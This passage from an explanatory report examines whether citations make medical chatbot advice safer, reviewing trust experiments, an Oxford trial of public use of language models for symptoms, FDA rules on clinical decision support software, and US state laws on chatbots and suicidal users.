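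The searches covered every subject, which is a more serious limitation for medicine. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine has much more reason to check a source than someone looking up the height of a mountain, so the rate for health questions could be higher. But many people open a page simply to read more, rather than to check a claim. Health summaries can also take longer to check. Those in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues averaged 283 words, while the typical summary in Pew's data had 67.

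### Do citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each group got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to pages that a search had found for that answer, while others got links to pages that the software had picked at random from other people's questions.

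Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did no better than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results are less clear. Trust averaged 7.55 when participants had looked at a random citation and 7.73 when the answer had no citation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

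Participants counted as looking at a citation if they moved the mouse over its number, which revealed the page's web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. For the rest, they could not tell a random link from a relevant one. The lower trust in random citations must therefore have come from the few answers people checked, or from chance differences between the groups. Chance is a real possibility because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them and some people are more trusting than others.

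Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, since people tend to monitor what they don't trust. But seeing a poor source could also have lowered participants' trust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

These ratings measure stated trust. Participants didn't have to act on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that citations lead patients to follow bad advice. It does suggest that a link can make an answer seem more reliable to readers who never look at the link, as Huang and Chang feared.

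Some papers report trust ratings given by a language model rather than by people. *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for traditional Chinese medicine on 25 cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Showing references raised the average score for evidence quality from 2.95 to 4.21 out of 5. However, the judge also received excerpts from the cited pages, as if it had opened every link, while most patients probably open none. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how patients would judge the answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a study with real users.

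### Good models, poor results

Even when a model can produce the right answer, the person using it may not reach that answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 British adults responded to medical scenarios as if they were at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

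The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
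| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People who weren't assigned a model chose the right action about as often as those who were, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The table shows two separate losses. First, the models named a relevant condition less often when talking to people than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and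 the other to lie down in a dark room.

Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% of the conditions correct.

Citations would probably do little about either loss. If the user hasn't mentioned a stiff neck, the model can't learn about it from a source. Sources also don't help much with choosing between suggestions. If a model tells someone with a sudden headache that the cause could be migraine, tension or bleeding, it can link each possibility to a good page showing that the condition causes headaches. A reader who checks all three links still won't know which condition applies.

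Command R+ searched the web before answering, but its users did no better than users of the other two models. This is weak evidence about retrieval, because Command R+ differed from those models in many other ways.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old, and the participants weren't ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but don't know whether users will benefit. Simulated users can't answer that question. When the researchers had a language model play the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and its results for each scenario showed no relationship to theirs.

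Medical training doesn't fully solve the problem, since the physicians in the randomised study by Wu and colleagues also left out a model's good suggestions.

### How many unsupported claims get through

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate what low rates of checking could mean. Suppose a chatbot gives health advice to 100,000 people, and 5,000 of the answers contain an unsupported claim about what the person should do next. Half of those 5,000 people would act on the claim if they didn't check it. Anyone who checks has a 60% chance of noticing that the source doesn't support the claim, and people who notice don't act on it.

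| Readers who check the claim | Stopped by checking | Still act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 2,485 |
| 10% | 150 | 2,350 |
| 50% | 750 | 1,750 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 1,000 |

Many unsupported claims are true, so these figures aren't counts of injuries. If one in five is false, about 497 people act on a false claim when 1% of readers check the sources, compared with 500 when nobody checks.

People may be more likely to check claims that look doubtful. But even if they checked these claims five times as often, or 5% of the time, checking would stop only 75 people from acting on an unsupported claim. Halving the number of unsupported claims would stop about 1,240. About 84% of readers would have to check to achieve the same result by checking alone.

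The links could even make matters worse. If 1% of readers check them, the links stop 15 people from acting on unsupported claims. But if the links also make the answers look trustworthy enough to persuade 16 more people to act on such claims, more people do so than would have without the links. The added trust also encourages people to follow sound advice, so whether the links do more good than harm depends on how good the answers are.

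Rare checks are more useful when many people see the same answer. If 1,000 people read the same flawed search summary, 1% check it and 60% of those who check notice the problem, the chance that at least one person notices is 99.8% (1 − 0.994^1000). But if only 1% of those who notice report it, the company has about a 6% chance of hearing about it. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so there may be no other reader to catch a mistake.

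Developers shouldn't count on patients to catch errors, but can use software to check citations before an answer appears and have clinicians review samples afterwards. Both checks need a record of the sources, so attribution can make answers safer even if patients never open a link.

### Making checks easier

Some patients will want to check the sources, and showing the relevant passage beside each claim can make this quicker. If finding the right sentence on a web page takes three minutes, checking six claims takes 18 minutes. If the passages are already beside the claims and each takes ten seconds to read, checking all six takes one minute.

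A short quotation can falsely reassure readers, however. The test by Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can quote a guideline accurately but too briefly to support the whole claim. A reader who sees the guideline's own words may not notice that the quotation leaves out the dose. The software could highlight the parts of a claim that the quotation doesn't cover, though it would need a reliable judge to find them.

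An answer can also include a label showing how strong its evidence is, such as "one trial, 40 people, eight weeks". With only a link, readers would have to read the paper to find this out. The letter grades in OpenEvidence are a simpler version of such a label. But people may trust the label as readily as they trust a link, even when the study is fake, like the bixonimania trial.

The studies described here offer little direct evidence on which design works best for patients. Ding and colleagues found that people shown five citations were more likely to look at a citation than people shown only one, but the display showed only a web address. In the Real-POCQi comparison, physicians barely agreed on which of two answers was easier to verify, so asking people how verifiable an answer seems may not be a good test.

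A better test would plant unsupported claims in some answers and count how many people act on them. The useful measure is

discrimination = share who follow sound advice − share who follow unsound advice

Suppose that when answers have ordinary links, 80% of readers follow sound advice and 70% follow unsound advice. When answers have quoted passages, the figures are 75% and 40%. Readers then follow the advice less often overall, but they are better at telling sound advice from unsound, with the gap rising from 10 to 35 percentage points. Ordinary links would still score higher in a survey that measured only trust.

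### When American law requires advice to be checkable

For some software that advises health professionals, the chance to check is a legal condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
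2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the sources, explain in plain language how the software works, and point out missing information about the patient. It also advises them to put the information most important to the decision first, and notes that some may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's recommendations in practice.

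Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It can qualify because it gives doctors the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments doesn't qualify, because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

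The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley. The new guidance changes how the FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers this outside the third criterion, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under those conditions, a program for doctors may recommend one particular antibiotic. This makes the fourth criterion more important, because the doctor has no alternatives on the screen to compare with the recommendation.

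The other change concerns software for urgent decisions, which used to fail the third criterion automatically. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of that language and now considers urgency under the fourth criterion. On January 29 the FDA reissued the guidance to delete leftover references. Software for urgent decisions still doesn't qualify, but now because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

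The FDA also discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the computer didn't mention it. Reviewing the sources mainly helps with the first error. The exemption depends on whether the software is designed to let doctors check its sources, so a program can qualify even if its users rarely open a study.

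The exemption doesn't cover patients because the third criterion in the law refers only to health professionals. According to the FDA, software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, no matter how many sources it shows. One of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. This distinction makes sense because the FDA assumes in its examples that users have enough time and training to assess the evidence, and many patients have neither.

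A product can meet the definition of a device without the FDA reviewing it before patients use it. The agency has separate policies of not enforcing the rules for some lower-risk software. The guidance is also non-binding, although the four criteria are law.

### Laws on chatbots and suicidal users

California puts the responsibility on the company instead of the reader. Its law SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The definition could include general-purpose chatbots, according to *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum.

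The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires referrals to crisis services and requires companies to publish details of their suicide protocols. It also says companies "shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a chatbot that refers everyone who describes a bad day could make more referrals than one that accurately recognises suicidal users. The count also won't measure whether users contacted the service they were referred to.

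Oregon's law, SB 1546, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Oregon Legislature's text requires companies to have a protocol that uses evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts or intent. Washington's law takes effect the same day and requires only "reasonable methods", but it also covers eating disorders.

California has since added protections for users under 18. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. The law requires crisis protocols, risk assessments and independent child-safety audits. An auditor can examine how a chatbot responds across many conversations, which a child using it can't do.

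None of these requirements obliges a company to show users citations. A company could comply by using evidence to design its risk detection. But SB 243 doesn't define "evidence-based", so it's unclear whether evidence for an existing suicide questionnaire is enough or the company has to test the chatbot itself. Researchers may have validated the questionnaire with people who answered every question directly, while a chatbot has to infer risk from whatever a user writes.
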